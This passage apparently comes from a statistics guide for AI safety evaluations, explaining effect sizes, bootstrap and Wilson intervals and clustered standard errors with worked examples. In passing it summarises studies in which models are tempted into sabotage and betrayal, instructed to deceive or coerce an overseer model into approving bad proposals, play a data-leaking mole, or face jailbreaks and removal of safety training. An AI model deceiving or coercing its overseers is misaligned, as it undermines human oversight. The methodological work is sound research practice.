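### The 2024 proposal for a normalized h

Because of these defects, *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new use for h, measuring how much a model's accuracy changes when someone rewords a question or adds typing errors without changing its meaning. Earlier work used the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of the score on the altered questions to the score on the original. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a drop rate of −7, so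 the rise counts eight times as much as the fall in an average. If the original score is zero and any altered version succeeds, the drop rate is undefined, and earlier studies left such questions out.

Ackerman and colleagues replaced the drop rate with h divided by π, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is defined even when a score is zero. On this measure, the same two changes score −0.5 and 0.5. In one of their examples, Llama 2 wrongly answered yes when asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but correctly answered two of five altered versions. The drop rate is undefined for this question because the original score is zero, while the normalized h is 0.44.

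Averaging the absolute values as well shows instability that the signed average hides. For Llama 3 on a set of factual questions, the signed average was −0.04 and the average absolute value was 0.15, because rewording changed many answers in both directions.

The proposal fixes a real problem, but it has only small advantages over a plain difference in scores, which is also symmetric and defined at zero. In these experiments each original question had one answer, scored 0 or 1, so each comparison started from an end of the scale, where the arcsine stretches distances most. If the original answer is right and one of five altered versions is wrong, the normalized h is −0.30. Cohen's threshold for a large effect is 0.8, or 0.25 after dividing by π, so a single wrong answer counts as a large effect for that question. The variance formula that justifies h also needs several responses of each kind.

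To support the measure, Ackerman and colleagues note that it has a correlation of about 0.995 with the drop rate when the original score is 1. But in that case both numbers depend only on the share of altered versions the model gets right, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that other effect sizes may be more natural for continuous scores.

### Graded outcomes

Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no, for example harmfulness from 0 to 10, and some experiments count events. For such outcomes, Cohen's d usually divides the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation:

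d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s, where s² = [ (n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂² ] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2).

Cohen gave d the same labels and cut-offs as h. The approximate standard error of d, which Aoki and colleagues used for the readings of their probe, is

SE(d) = √( 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂)) ).

The last term is the uncertainty from estimating the standard deviation, and for small effects it hardly matters.

In small samples, d tends to be too large. Hedges' g corrects this by multiplying d by about 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9). With 1,000 responses per condition, the correction is negligible. With three training runs per condition, the factor is 0.80, so a d of 1.0 becomes a g of 0.8.

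Means and standard deviations describe lopsided data badly, such as counts that are mostly zero with a few very high values. Two related measures use only the order of the observations. The probability of superiority is the chance that a random response from one condition scores higher than a random response from the other, with ties counted as half. Cliff's delta is the chance that it scores higher minus the chance that it scores lower:

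δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y) = 2 × (probability of superiority) − 1.

Cliff's δ runs from −1 to 1. If both conditions follow normal distributions with the same spread, a Cohen's d of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of superiority of 64% and a δ of 0.28. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses δ as its main effect size and puts d in a footnote because its counts are skewed and include many zeros.

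The usual labels for δ are negligible below 0.147, small up to 0.33, medium up to 0.474 and large beyond that, and they don't agree with Cohen's. For yes-or-no outcomes, δ is p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁), which simplifies to the rate difference, p₁ − p₂. The invented experiment has a δ of 0.12, which counts as negligible, but its h of 0.283 is above Cohen's value for a small effect. Both labels describe the same data, so neither is evidence about how much the warning matters.

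### Whose standard deviation?

A value of d means little until the reader knows what varied in the denominator. Suppose a judge scores harm from 0 to 10, and a warning lowers the average from 3.0 to 2.4. There are 100 scenarios with 10 responses each per condition. Within each condition, the scenarios' true averages have a standard deviation of 1, and responses to the same scenario have a standard deviation of 2.83. The difference of 0.6 then gives three values of d:

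| What the standard deviation describes | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Scenario averages over 10 responses | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Averages of whole reruns with new sampling seeds | 0.089 | 6.7 |

The variances explain the pattern. A single response has variance 1 + 8 = 9. Averaging ten responses cuts the 8 to 0.8, so a scenario average has variance 1.8. A rerun keeps the same scenarios, which removes the 1, and averages 1,000 responses, which cuts the 8 to 0.008. Using more responses per rerun would raise the last d further without any change in the model's behaviour, which is one way studies arrive at values near 10. For the effect on an individual response, the relevant d is 0.20.

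The choice of formula can also change whether a published effect counts as large. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured how much more strongly models attributed emotional traits to women than to men. For Claude in Korean, the gap in fearfulness was 0.496 on a five-point scale. The formula used throughout the paper, from the personality researchers Lee and Ashton, gives a d of 1.44, while using the pooled standard deviation gives 0.81. For anxiety, the two values were 1.34 and 0.64. The direction never changed, but the paper's statement that the effects are large under every formula is too strong, since 0.64 is below Cohen's benchmark of 0.8 for a large effect.

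### How recent studies report effects

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) reports differences in points. Fig is software that modifies text games to tempt a model into a chosen behaviour, such as betrayal or sabotage. Gu and colleagues compared modified games with matched controls, using five models and three trials per model. They subtracted the control result from the modified result in each pair of trials, then averaged first over trials, then over models, then over games.

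Across six behaviours, the modifications raised the rate of attempts by 10.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 18.1). The estimates for single behaviours were much less certain. Sabotage rose by 16.0 points (2.0 to 32.0) and betrayal by 9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9). The number of games per extra attempt is hard to interpret when the interval for the difference includes zero, as it does for betrayal. The betrayal estimate is one extra attempt per 10.6 games, but the interval runs from one extra per 3.1 games, through infinity (no difference), to one fewer per 6.6.

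The paper's abstract gives the overall result as an increase of 10.9%, which differs from an increase of 10.9 percentage points. From a control rate of 30%, the first leads to 33.3% and the second to 40.9%. The table of results shows that the increase is in points, but it omits the rates in the two conditions, so readers can't calculate a ratio. Elsewhere Gu and colleagues do give counts. In one game, attempts at deceptive signalling rose from 2 of 12 episodes to 8 of 12. Readers can calculate from these counts that the rate rose by 50 points, or quadrupled, that the odds rose tenfold and that h is 1.07. They can also see that the samples were tiny. If the episodes were independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.036.

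*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports effects in percentage points with 95% intervals. One model asked another, acting as an overseer, to approve proposals that deserved rejection. Instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31.20 points, instructions to persuade by 18.94 and instructions to coerce by 5.72. The estimate for coercion was 14.96 points among runs where the model attempted it and followed its other instructions. Much of the gap between the two coercion estimates arose because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. The 5.72-point estimate is the effect of giving a model the instruction, while the 14.96-point estimate describes what happens when a model acts on it. The second is less reliable because the models that comply may differ from those that refuse.

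Smith and colleagues also had models negotiate a meeting time, with a score of 1 for the preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a bad one or no agreement. Instructions to persuade hardly changed the average score, but the share of runs that ended in the preferred slot rose from 2.7% to 36.3%, while 34.9% ended with no agreement. A d calculated from those scores would also be close to zero, so the change is visible only when the share of each outcome is reported separately.

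Ferrel (2026), *HBEE*, uses Cliff's delta as its main effect size. The study simulates a company with 100 employees, all played by a language model. In some runs, one employee was a mole with orders to leak data. Ferrel counted how many colleagues suspected the mole in each of 40 runs, and how many suspected a randomly chosen employee in each of 20 runs without a mole. The median was 0 for the mole and 2 for the random employee, and δ was −0.694, with a 95% interval from −0.855 to −0.519. Ferrel had predicted a positive δ, which would have meant that the mole tended to draw more suspicion.

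The result is easy to check because Ferrel also reports the Mann–Whitney U, the number of mole–employee pairs in which the mole drew more suspicion, counting ties as half. It was 122.5 out of 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, so the probability of superiority is 15% and δ = 2 × 122.5/800 − 1 = −0.694. The medians Ferrel reports are just as important, because they show that the effect, which Ferrel calls large, is a difference of about two suspicious colleagues out of 99. Ferrel attributes the effect to the moles' instructions to avoid attention, but half of the 40 moles had no such instructions, so this δ can't isolate the effect of concealment.

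### Which number should come first

A report should normally start with the counts and rates in each condition and the difference between them, then give a standardized measure. A reader can calculate every measure discussed here for yes-or-no outcomes from counts such as 300 of 1,000 and 180 of 1,000, but can't recover the rates from h alone. For graded outcomes, the report should replace the counts and rates with the mean, standard deviation and number of observations in each condition, on the original scale.

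For medical trials, CONSORT recommends reporting the result in each group and, for yes-or-no outcomes, both an absolute and a relative effect size. Yet reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8 to 20% of trials reported both effect sizes. Reporting both takes little space. For example, *ObjexMT* (2025), which tests whether models can identify the hidden aim of a multi-turn jailbreak, reports a difference of 12.2 points between Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1, a ratio of 1.25, a Cohen's h of 0.247 and one extra correct answer per 8.2 dialogues. The difference and the ratio together imply accuracies of about 61% and 49%.

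It still makes sense to put the standardized measure first when the original units mean nothing to readers. Aoki and colleagues measured changes in a probe's output, and readers can't interpret a change on that scale without knowing how much the output usually varies. A standardized measure also helps when comparing effects across outcomes. If a warning lowers the harmful rate by 12 points, a judge's score by 0.6 and the number of reckless actions per run by 1.5, readers need a common scale to tell which changed most. A meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies, often has to convert them to a common scale for the same reason. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for large evaluations, reports d, g and the odds ratio as its effect sizes alongside p-values.

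The case for standardized effect sizes is strongest for arbitrary scales and weak for rates, which already share a unit. It also depends on every study using the same denominator. If a meta-analysis mixed a d based on single responses with one based on averages of reruns, it would compare 0.20 with 6.7 for the same change. If each study reports its raw figures and standard deviations, the meta-analyst can choose one denominator and apply it to all of them.

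## How a bootstrap interval is computed and when it fails

The rate difference, the rate ratio and Cohen's h each need their own standard-error formula. For other statistics, such as a median or a measure of agreement between judges, the formula is hard to derive or works badly. The bootstrap replaces these formulas with one procedure. Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979 in *Bootstrap Methods: Another Look at the Jackknife*, and his 1993 textbook with Robert Tibshirani, *An Introduction to the Bootstrap*, is still a common reference.

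Nobody can afford to repeat an experiment thousands of times to see how much an estimate varies, so the bootstrap imitates the repetitions by drawing new data sets from the observed one. For a sample of n observations, the steps are:

1. Draw n observations at random with replacement, meaning that each one goes back before the next draw. Some observations will appear several times and others not at all.
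2. Compute the statistic on this new data set, the resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps B times, where B is usually between 1,000 and 10,000.
4. Sort the B results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

To compare two independent conditions, the analyst resamples each condition separately and computes the difference between them each time.

For yes-or-no responses, probability theory gives the bootstrap result without any resampling. In the invented experiment, each draw from the baseline responses has a 30% chance of being harmful, so the number of harmful responses in a resample follows the binomial distribution that underlies the formula p(1 − p)/n. Bootstrapping the 2,000 responses therefore gives the same interval for the rate difference as the naive analysis, 8.3 to 15.7 points. Both methods assume that responses are independent, which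 drawing whole scenarios would avoid.

### A bootstrap worked by hand

Suppose a judge scores four responses for harmfulness from 0 to 10 and gives 0, 1, 2 and 9, for a mean of 3. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely ways to draw four scores with replacement, few enough to count by hand.

Since 2.5% of 256 is 6.4, the lower end of the interval is the seventh smallest resampled mean, and the upper end is the seventh largest. One resample has four 0s (total 0), four have three 0s and a 1 (total 1), and ten have scores that total 2, so the seventh smallest total is 2, a mean of 0.5. At the upper end, one resample has four 9s (total 36), four have three 9s and a 2 (total 29), and four have three 9s and a 1 (total 28), so the seventh largest total is 28, a mean of 7.0.

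The interval is 0.5 to 7.0. It extends 2.5 below the estimate and 4 above because the single high score skews the distribution of resampled means.

### The percentile, basic and BCa intervals

Reading off the percentiles directly gives the percentile interval. The basic interval uses the same resamples but treats their distances from the estimate as errors. In the example, resampled means reach 4 above the original mean of 3. If the original mean could be too high by the same amount, the true mean could be as low as 3 − 4 = −1. The basic interval therefore reflects the percentile interval about the estimate:

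lower end = 2 × estimate − 97.5th percentile,

upper end = 2 × estimate − 2.5th percentile.

For the four scores, this gives an interval of −1.0 to 5.5. The reasoning is sensible, but the lower end is impossible on a scale that starts at 0. The percentile interval can't extend beyond the scale, because every resampled mean is an average of observed scores.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which Efron proposed in 1987, also reads off percentiles but chooses different ones. It uses two corrections:

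z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled estimates below the original estimate),

a = Σdᵢ³ / [ 6 (Σdᵢ²)^(3/2) ].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a z value into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The first correction, z₀, is zero if half the resampled estimates fall below the original, so it measures bias in the middle of the distribution. To get a, the analyst leaves out each observation in turn and recomputes the statistic. Each dᵢ is the average of these recomputed values minus the value without observation i. The result measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes, which for a mean depends on skewness. The lower end of the interval is then at the percentile

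Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) ),

and the upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If both corrections are zero, these are the ordinary 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Of the 256 resampled means, 121 are below 3 and 28 are exactly 3. Counting each tie as half, 52.7% are below 3, which gives a z₀ of 0.07. With a = 0.085, BCa uses the 5.9th and 99.4th percentiles, so the interval is 0.75 to 7.25. Both ends have moved up, in the opposite direction from the basic interval.

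Bootstrap intervals from four observations are not very reliable. With n observations, the spread of the resampled means is √((n − 1)/n) times what it should be, which makes it 13% too small for four observations, 5% for ten and 0.5% for a hundred. The percentile method also does not account for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from so few observations.

In larger samples with little skew, the three variants give nearly the same interval. In the invented experiment, they all give 8.3 to 15.7 points. A post on the engineering blog of Indeed, a job-search company, tested BCa by simulating a classifier with four labels and a true accuracy of 70%, with 2,000 data sets per setting and 5,000 resamples per data set. For accuracy, BCa made no measurable difference. For Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, it raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 points, for example from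 93.9% to 94.2% with 100 inputs. Each change was within the simulation's noise, but all were in the same direction. BCa's corrections matter most in small, skewed samples, but they are also least reliable there because BCa estimates them from the same data.

### The number of resamples and the bootstrap's seed

Because the resamples are random, two runs of the bootstrap on the same data give slightly different intervals. In the invented experiment, each end of the interval for the rate difference varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.16 points for B = 1,000 and 0.05 points for B = 10,000. A larger B reduces only this variation. Even after a million resamples, the interval will be about 7.4 points wide, because the experiment still has only 2,000 responses. In the example with four scores, only 35 different sets of scores are possible, whatever the value of B.

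Efron and Tibshirani advise that a standard error seldom needs more than 200 resamples, but that an interval needs many more because its ends depend on the few most extreme results. Resampling a few thousand responses 10,000 times usually takes seconds, so there is little reason to use fewer resamples.

Analysts should fix and report the seed of the bootstrap's random number generator so that others can reproduce the interval exactly. This seed is separate from those that control a model's training or its responses, so changing it tests the computation but provides no evidence about the model. If a conclusion changes with the bootstrap's seed, the number of resamples, B, is too small or the result is too close to the threshold to support a firm conclusion.

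### No harmful responses in 100

If all 100 of a model's responses are harmless, every resample is also all harmless, and the percentile interval is 0 to 0% whatever the value of B. The normal formula gives the same interval because p(1 − p)/n is zero, and BCa can't be computed because its acceleration a is zero divided by zero. A model with a true harm rate of 1% produces no harmful responses in 37% of samples of this size, so the bootstrap's 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

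Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this problem. The normal formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate p. Wilson's method instead considers each possible true rate θ, uses the standard error that θ would imply, and keeps θ if

|p − θ| ≤ z √( θ(1 − θ)/n ),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose solutions are the ends of the interval:

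[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

When p is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 0 of 100 this is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. For x harmful responses out of n, its lower end is the rate at which x or more harmful responses would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Its coverage is never below 95%, but this guarantee makes it wider than necessary for most rates.

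The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the data. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the distribution after x harmful responses in n is

Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x),

and the interval runs between its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside. A confidence interval doesn't support that statement, because its 95% refers to repetitions of the experiment.

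| Harmful responses | Normal formula | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 3.6% | 0.0 to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0 to 3.0% | 0 to 3% | 0.2 to 5.4% | 0.0 to 5.4% | 0.2 to 5.4% |
| 5 of 100 | 0.7 to 9.3% | 1 to 10% | 2.2 to 11.2% | 1.6 to 11.3% | 2.2 to 11.2% |
| 30 of 100 | 21.0 to 39.0% | 21 to 39% | 21.9 to 39.6% | 21.2 to 40.0% | 21.9 to 39.6% |

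The choice of interval method hardly matters when there are 30 harmful responses. When there are five or fewer, the upper limits of the normal and bootstrap intervals are too low, which makes a model look safer than the data justify.

Zero counts occur in published safety results. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that compares incoming prompts with a memory of past attacks. On 320 harmful prompts disguised by a method called FlipAttack, the attack success rate was 0.0%, averaged over three seeds. They report Wilson intervals for every entry in their main results, which is good practice because a bootstrap interval would have run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson upper limit for 0 of 320 is 1.2%. Treating the three seeds as 960 separate prompts would lower the limit to 0.4%, but the second and third seeds reused the same 320 prompts. Under the same attack, an AI agent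 with no filter accepted all 176 harmful tasks, which gives a Wilson lower limit of 97.9%.

### How the intervals performed in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The normal formula is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues were concerned with small, specialised tests, such as one with 15 competition problems and another with 75 machine-learning tasks.

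The simulation used 100 true accuracies drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. For each accuracy, it generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. It then measured how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap. Repeating the simulation with five seeds barely changed the results.

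Normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than their stated level, especially in the smaller data sets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals were close to their stated level at every size, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

Much of this failure comes from data sets in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If all true accuracies are equally likely, the probability of such a data set on a test with n questions is 2/(n + 1), which is 50% for three questions, 18% for ten and 2% for a hundred. The normal and bootstrap intervals then have zero width and never contain the true accuracy. With 100 questions, these data sets account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 percentage points of missing coverage.

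The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this test because the accuracies were drawn from the same prior that it assumes, which guarantees that a 95% credible interval covers the truth 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatched prior made some Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal formula. The Wilson interval's good performance is stronger evidence because it uses no prior.

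They also simulated tests with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one reading passage. In small data sets, neither the normal formula nor the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends reached the stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group reached it at every size. That model draws 10,000 combinations of overall accuracy and similarity within groups from the prior, then weights each combination by how well it predicts the data. Even when the simulations varied the accuracies, they always drew the similarity within groups from the distribution the model assumes, so the model's performance is untested when that assumption is wrong. The assumed distribution also implies strong clustering, with about 60% of the variance between groups on average.

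For the difference between two models tested on separate questions, the normal formula again had low coverage in small samples. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t-distribution, the usual small-sample adjustment, improved coverage but made some intervals more than 100 percentage points wide. Bayesian intervals performed well for both the difference and the odds ratio. To compute one, the analyst draws a rate for each model from its Beta distribution, calculates the difference or odds ratio, repeats this a few thousand times and takes percentiles of the results. In the invented experiment, this gives an interval of 8.3 to 15.7 points, the same as the naive analysis.

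The usual interval for the logarithm of the odds ratio rests on the CLT and the delta method, so Bowyer and colleagues go too far in saying that the CLT can't produce an interval for the odds ratio. They instead tested an interval based on Fisher's exact test, which was too wide and had an infinite width in 43.5% of data sets with three questions and 1.9% of those with 100.

They mention that a method by Newcombe works better than the normal formula for differences, but they consider it harder to implement. It needs only the two Wilson intervals. If these run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the interval for p₁ − p₂ is

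lower end = p₁ − p₂ − √( (p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)² ),

upper end = p₁ − p₂ + √( (u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)² ).

Suppose one condition has 5 harmful responses in 100 and the other has none. The normal formula gives an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points for the difference, and Newcombe's method gives 0.3 to 11.2. The evidence for a difference is borderline, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.059.

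When both models answered the same questions, all the non-Bayesian methods performed poorly in small samples. But when the two models had the same true accuracy, which is the case that matters most for false alarms, the normal interval for paired differences had coverage very similar to the Bayesian interval's. The Bayesian method did better when the models' true accuracies were far apart.

The last simulation used F1, a score for classifiers such as jailbreak detectors. F1 is usually the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the detector flags). The bootstrap's coverage was again too low, while intervals from a Bayesian model of the four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives) had coverage close to the stated level. Choi and colleagues score their filter with a different F1, which combines the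 share of harmful prompts it blocks with the share of benign prompts it admits. An analyst can get an interval for that version by drawing the two shares from separate Beta distributions and computing F1 from each pair of draws.

### The case for simpler methods

Miller considers the bootstrap "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used", a view Indeed quotes and partly accepts. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five answers to each, bootstrap intervals had 95.2% coverage and intervals from the normal formula had 94.7%, with almost identical widths. Even so, Indeed prefers the bootstrap as a default because the same code works for skewed costs, kappa and other statistics that would each need a new formula.

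Indeed's results appear to contradict those of Bowyer and colleagues, probably because the two used different true rates. In Indeed's simulation, with one answer to each of 100 inputs, the bootstrap's coverage was 95.2%, close to the intended 95%. Indeed fixed the true rate at 70%, where samples of 100 are almost never all right or all wrong, while Bowyer and colleagues included rates near 0 and 100%. Exact calculation supports this explanation. With 100 independent responses, the normal formula's coverage is about 95% when the true rate is 30% but only 88% when it is 5%. Wilson's coverage at a true rate of 5% is 97%.

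Safety experiments often measure rare behaviour, so Bowyer and colleagues' results are more relevant for a single rate of harm. They agree that the normal formula works when its assumptions hold, but they avoid naming a sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the better methods take almost no time to run. The slowest in their comparison took 200 milliseconds, so an analyst has little to gain from deciding whether a sample is large enough for the normal formula.

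### Statistics that select the best result

Bootstrap intervals can also mislead when the statistic involves picking the highest or best of several values. For example, suppose the statistic is the highest harm score among 100 responses. No resample can contain a score above the observed maximum, and 63% of resamples contain that maximum. The interval therefore can't extend above it, even though further testing could easily find a higher score.

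A less obvious case is *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026), which presents a tool that examines a model's activations for signs that someone has removed its safety training. The tool runs 16 pairs of harmful and benign prompts, such as a question about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. At each of several layers, it finds the direction from the average activation for the benign prompts to the average for the harmful ones, then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction, in pooled standard deviations. The highest score across the layers is the model's final score. It is a kind of Cohen's d, and a model passes if it scores above 3.5.

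The safety-trained model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, which is above its own 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95, computed from 1,000 resamples of the prompt pairs. Messenger explains that the tool fits a direction to these particular prompts, which biases the score upward, and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. Under that rule, four of the six safety-trained models that passed would fail.

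This explanation is incomplete because, although selection biases the score upward, repeating the selection in every resample normally pushes the resampled scores higher still. If two layers both score 4 and resampling changes each score independently with a standard deviation of 1, the higher of the two averages 4.56 across resamples, so the original score of 4 would tend to fall in the lower part of its interval. Two models without safety training fit this pattern, with scores of 0.69 and 0.48 that were below their respective intervals of 0.76 to 2.70 and 0.52 to 1.63. Something else must have lowered the resampled scores for the model that scored 8.37. One possible cause is the repeated prompt pairs in each resample, which change the chosen direction and the standard deviations as well as the averages.

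The lower end isn't always the cautious choice either, since for those two models it is higher than the original score. An estimate outside its own percentile interval is a sign that the resamples don't behave like repetitions of the experiment, and then neither end of the interval is reliable. A better remedy is to choose the layer and direction with some of the prompt pairs and measure the separation on the others. Messenger suggests doing this through cross-validated selection in future versions. Similarly, an experimenter who reports the most effective of several jailbreaks or warnings can choose it on one set of scenarios and estimate its effect on another.

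### Which interval suits which statistic

For independent observations, these are reasonable defaults:

| Statistic | Interval |
|---|---|
| One rate | Wilson or Beta-Bernoulli |
| One rate, where coverage must never fall below 95% | Clopper–Pearson |
| Difference between two rates, with at least 20 harmful and 20 harmless responses per condition | Normal formula or percentile bootstrap |
| Difference between two rates, with fewer of either kind | Newcombe or draws from two Beta distributions |
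| Rate ratio or odds ratio | Normal formula on the logarithm, or Beta draws if a count is small or zero |
| Difference on shared scenarios | Normal formula on the per-scenario differences, or a paired Bayesian model if there are few scenarios |
| Mean score with little skew | t-interval or percentile bootstrap |
| Mean of skewed scores, kappa or Cliff's delta | BCa bootstrap, with at least 100 observations if possible |
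| F1 from a small test | Bayesian model of the outcome counts |
| Highest or best of several results | Selection on one part of the data and an ordinary interval on the rest |

The limits of 20 and 100 are rules of thumb. A quick check is to simulate data sets with a known true value close to the observed one, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the true value.

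## Choosing what to resample: responses, scenarios or whole groups

The invented experiment uses only 100 scenarios, and the ten responses to each one within a condition tend to get the same label.

Suppose 30% of responses are harmful, and two responses to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. If one response to a scenario is harmful, the chance that the next one is harmful rises to 65%, and if it is harmless, the chance falls to 15%. A second response to the same scenario therefore adds less information than a response to a new scenario, and a tenth adds very little.

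### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two responses to the same scenario. For yes-or-no labels, it equals the variance of the scenarios' true rates divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if every scenario has the same true rate, and 1 if all responses to the same scenario get the same label.

Suppose each response has variance σ² and each scenario has m responses. The variance of a scenario's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

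Var(total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ].

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the scenario's rate, and averaging over k independent scenarios divides that by k:

Var(rate) = ( σ² / km ) × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ].

The first factor is the naive variance for km independent responses. The second is the design effect, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965 for planning surveys. With ten responses per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so every standard error is multiplied by √5.5 ≈ 2.35. The standard error of the 12-point difference rises from 1.89 to 4.43 points, z falls from 6.35 to 2.71, and the p-value rises from about 2 in 10 billion to 0.007.

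The 1,000 responses in each condition give about as much information as 1,000/5.5 ≈ 182 independent ones. Sampling more responses per scenario would barely raise this number, because it cannot exceed k/ρ = 200.

An analyst with the same number of responses for every scenario can compute each scenario's rate and treat the 100 rates as the data, without estimating ρ. At baseline, these rates would have a standard deviation of 34 points, and dividing by √100 gives the clustered standard error of 3.4 points.

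Miller brought clustered standard errors, an established tool in the social sciences, into language-model evaluation. The formula also works for clusters of unequal size:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

Here s_ic is the score of item i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall mean, n is the total number of items and SE is the naive standard error. Each product is positive when two scores from one cluster fall on the same side of the mean, so agreement within clusters raises the standard error.

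Miller's clusters were groups of related questions. With Anthropic models, adjusting for them tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made little difference (0.46 to 0.51). On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

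The range of ρ is even wider across other tests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates maths problems by changing the details in fixed templates. ρ was 0.74, so ten variants of one template carried little more information than one. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.7 points if they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software repositories, ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random.

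### Pairing by scenario

The standard error of 4.43 points is too large, because it treats the two conditions as if they used different scenarios. Both used the same 100, and a scenario that tempts the model at baseline probably also tempts it after a warning. Subtracting one rate from the other within each scenario cancels this shared part. Miller gives the resulting standard error as

SE(paired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ ),

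where r is the correlation between the two conditions' scores. In the invented experiment, the scores are the scenario rates. Their clustered standard errors are 3.40 and 2.85 points, and if r is 0.6,

√( 3.40² + 2.85² − 2 × 0.6 × 3.40 × 2.85 ) = 2.84 points.

| Analysis | Standard error | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.89 points | 6.35 | 8.3 to 15.7 points |
| Clustered by scenario | 4.43 points | 2.71 | 3.3 to 20.7 points |
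| Clustered and paired | 2.84 points | 4.23 | 6.4 to 17.6 points |

The last row is the right one for a claim about scenarios of this kind. The warning clearly works, but the experiment measured its effect less precisely than the naive analysis suggested.

Computing 100 differences, one per scenario, and dividing their standard deviation (28.4 points) by √100 gives the same result. Readers can't do this from overall rates alone, so Miller asks that published comparisons include the paired standard error and the correlation. Pairing widens the interval only if r is negative, which would mean that scenarios more likely to cause harm in one condition tended to be less likely to cause it in the other.

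The bootstrap version resamples scenarios instead of responses:

1. Put all the responses to each scenario, from both conditions, into one record.
2. Draw 100 records at random with replacement. A scenario drawn twice counts twice in both conditions.
3. Compute the baseline rate and the warning rate in the resample, and subtract.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

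This gives an interval of about 6.4 to 17.6 points. To use a rate ratio or Cohen's h instead, the analyst only needs to change step 3. Drawing scenarios separately for each condition would break the pairing and return the standard error to 4.43.

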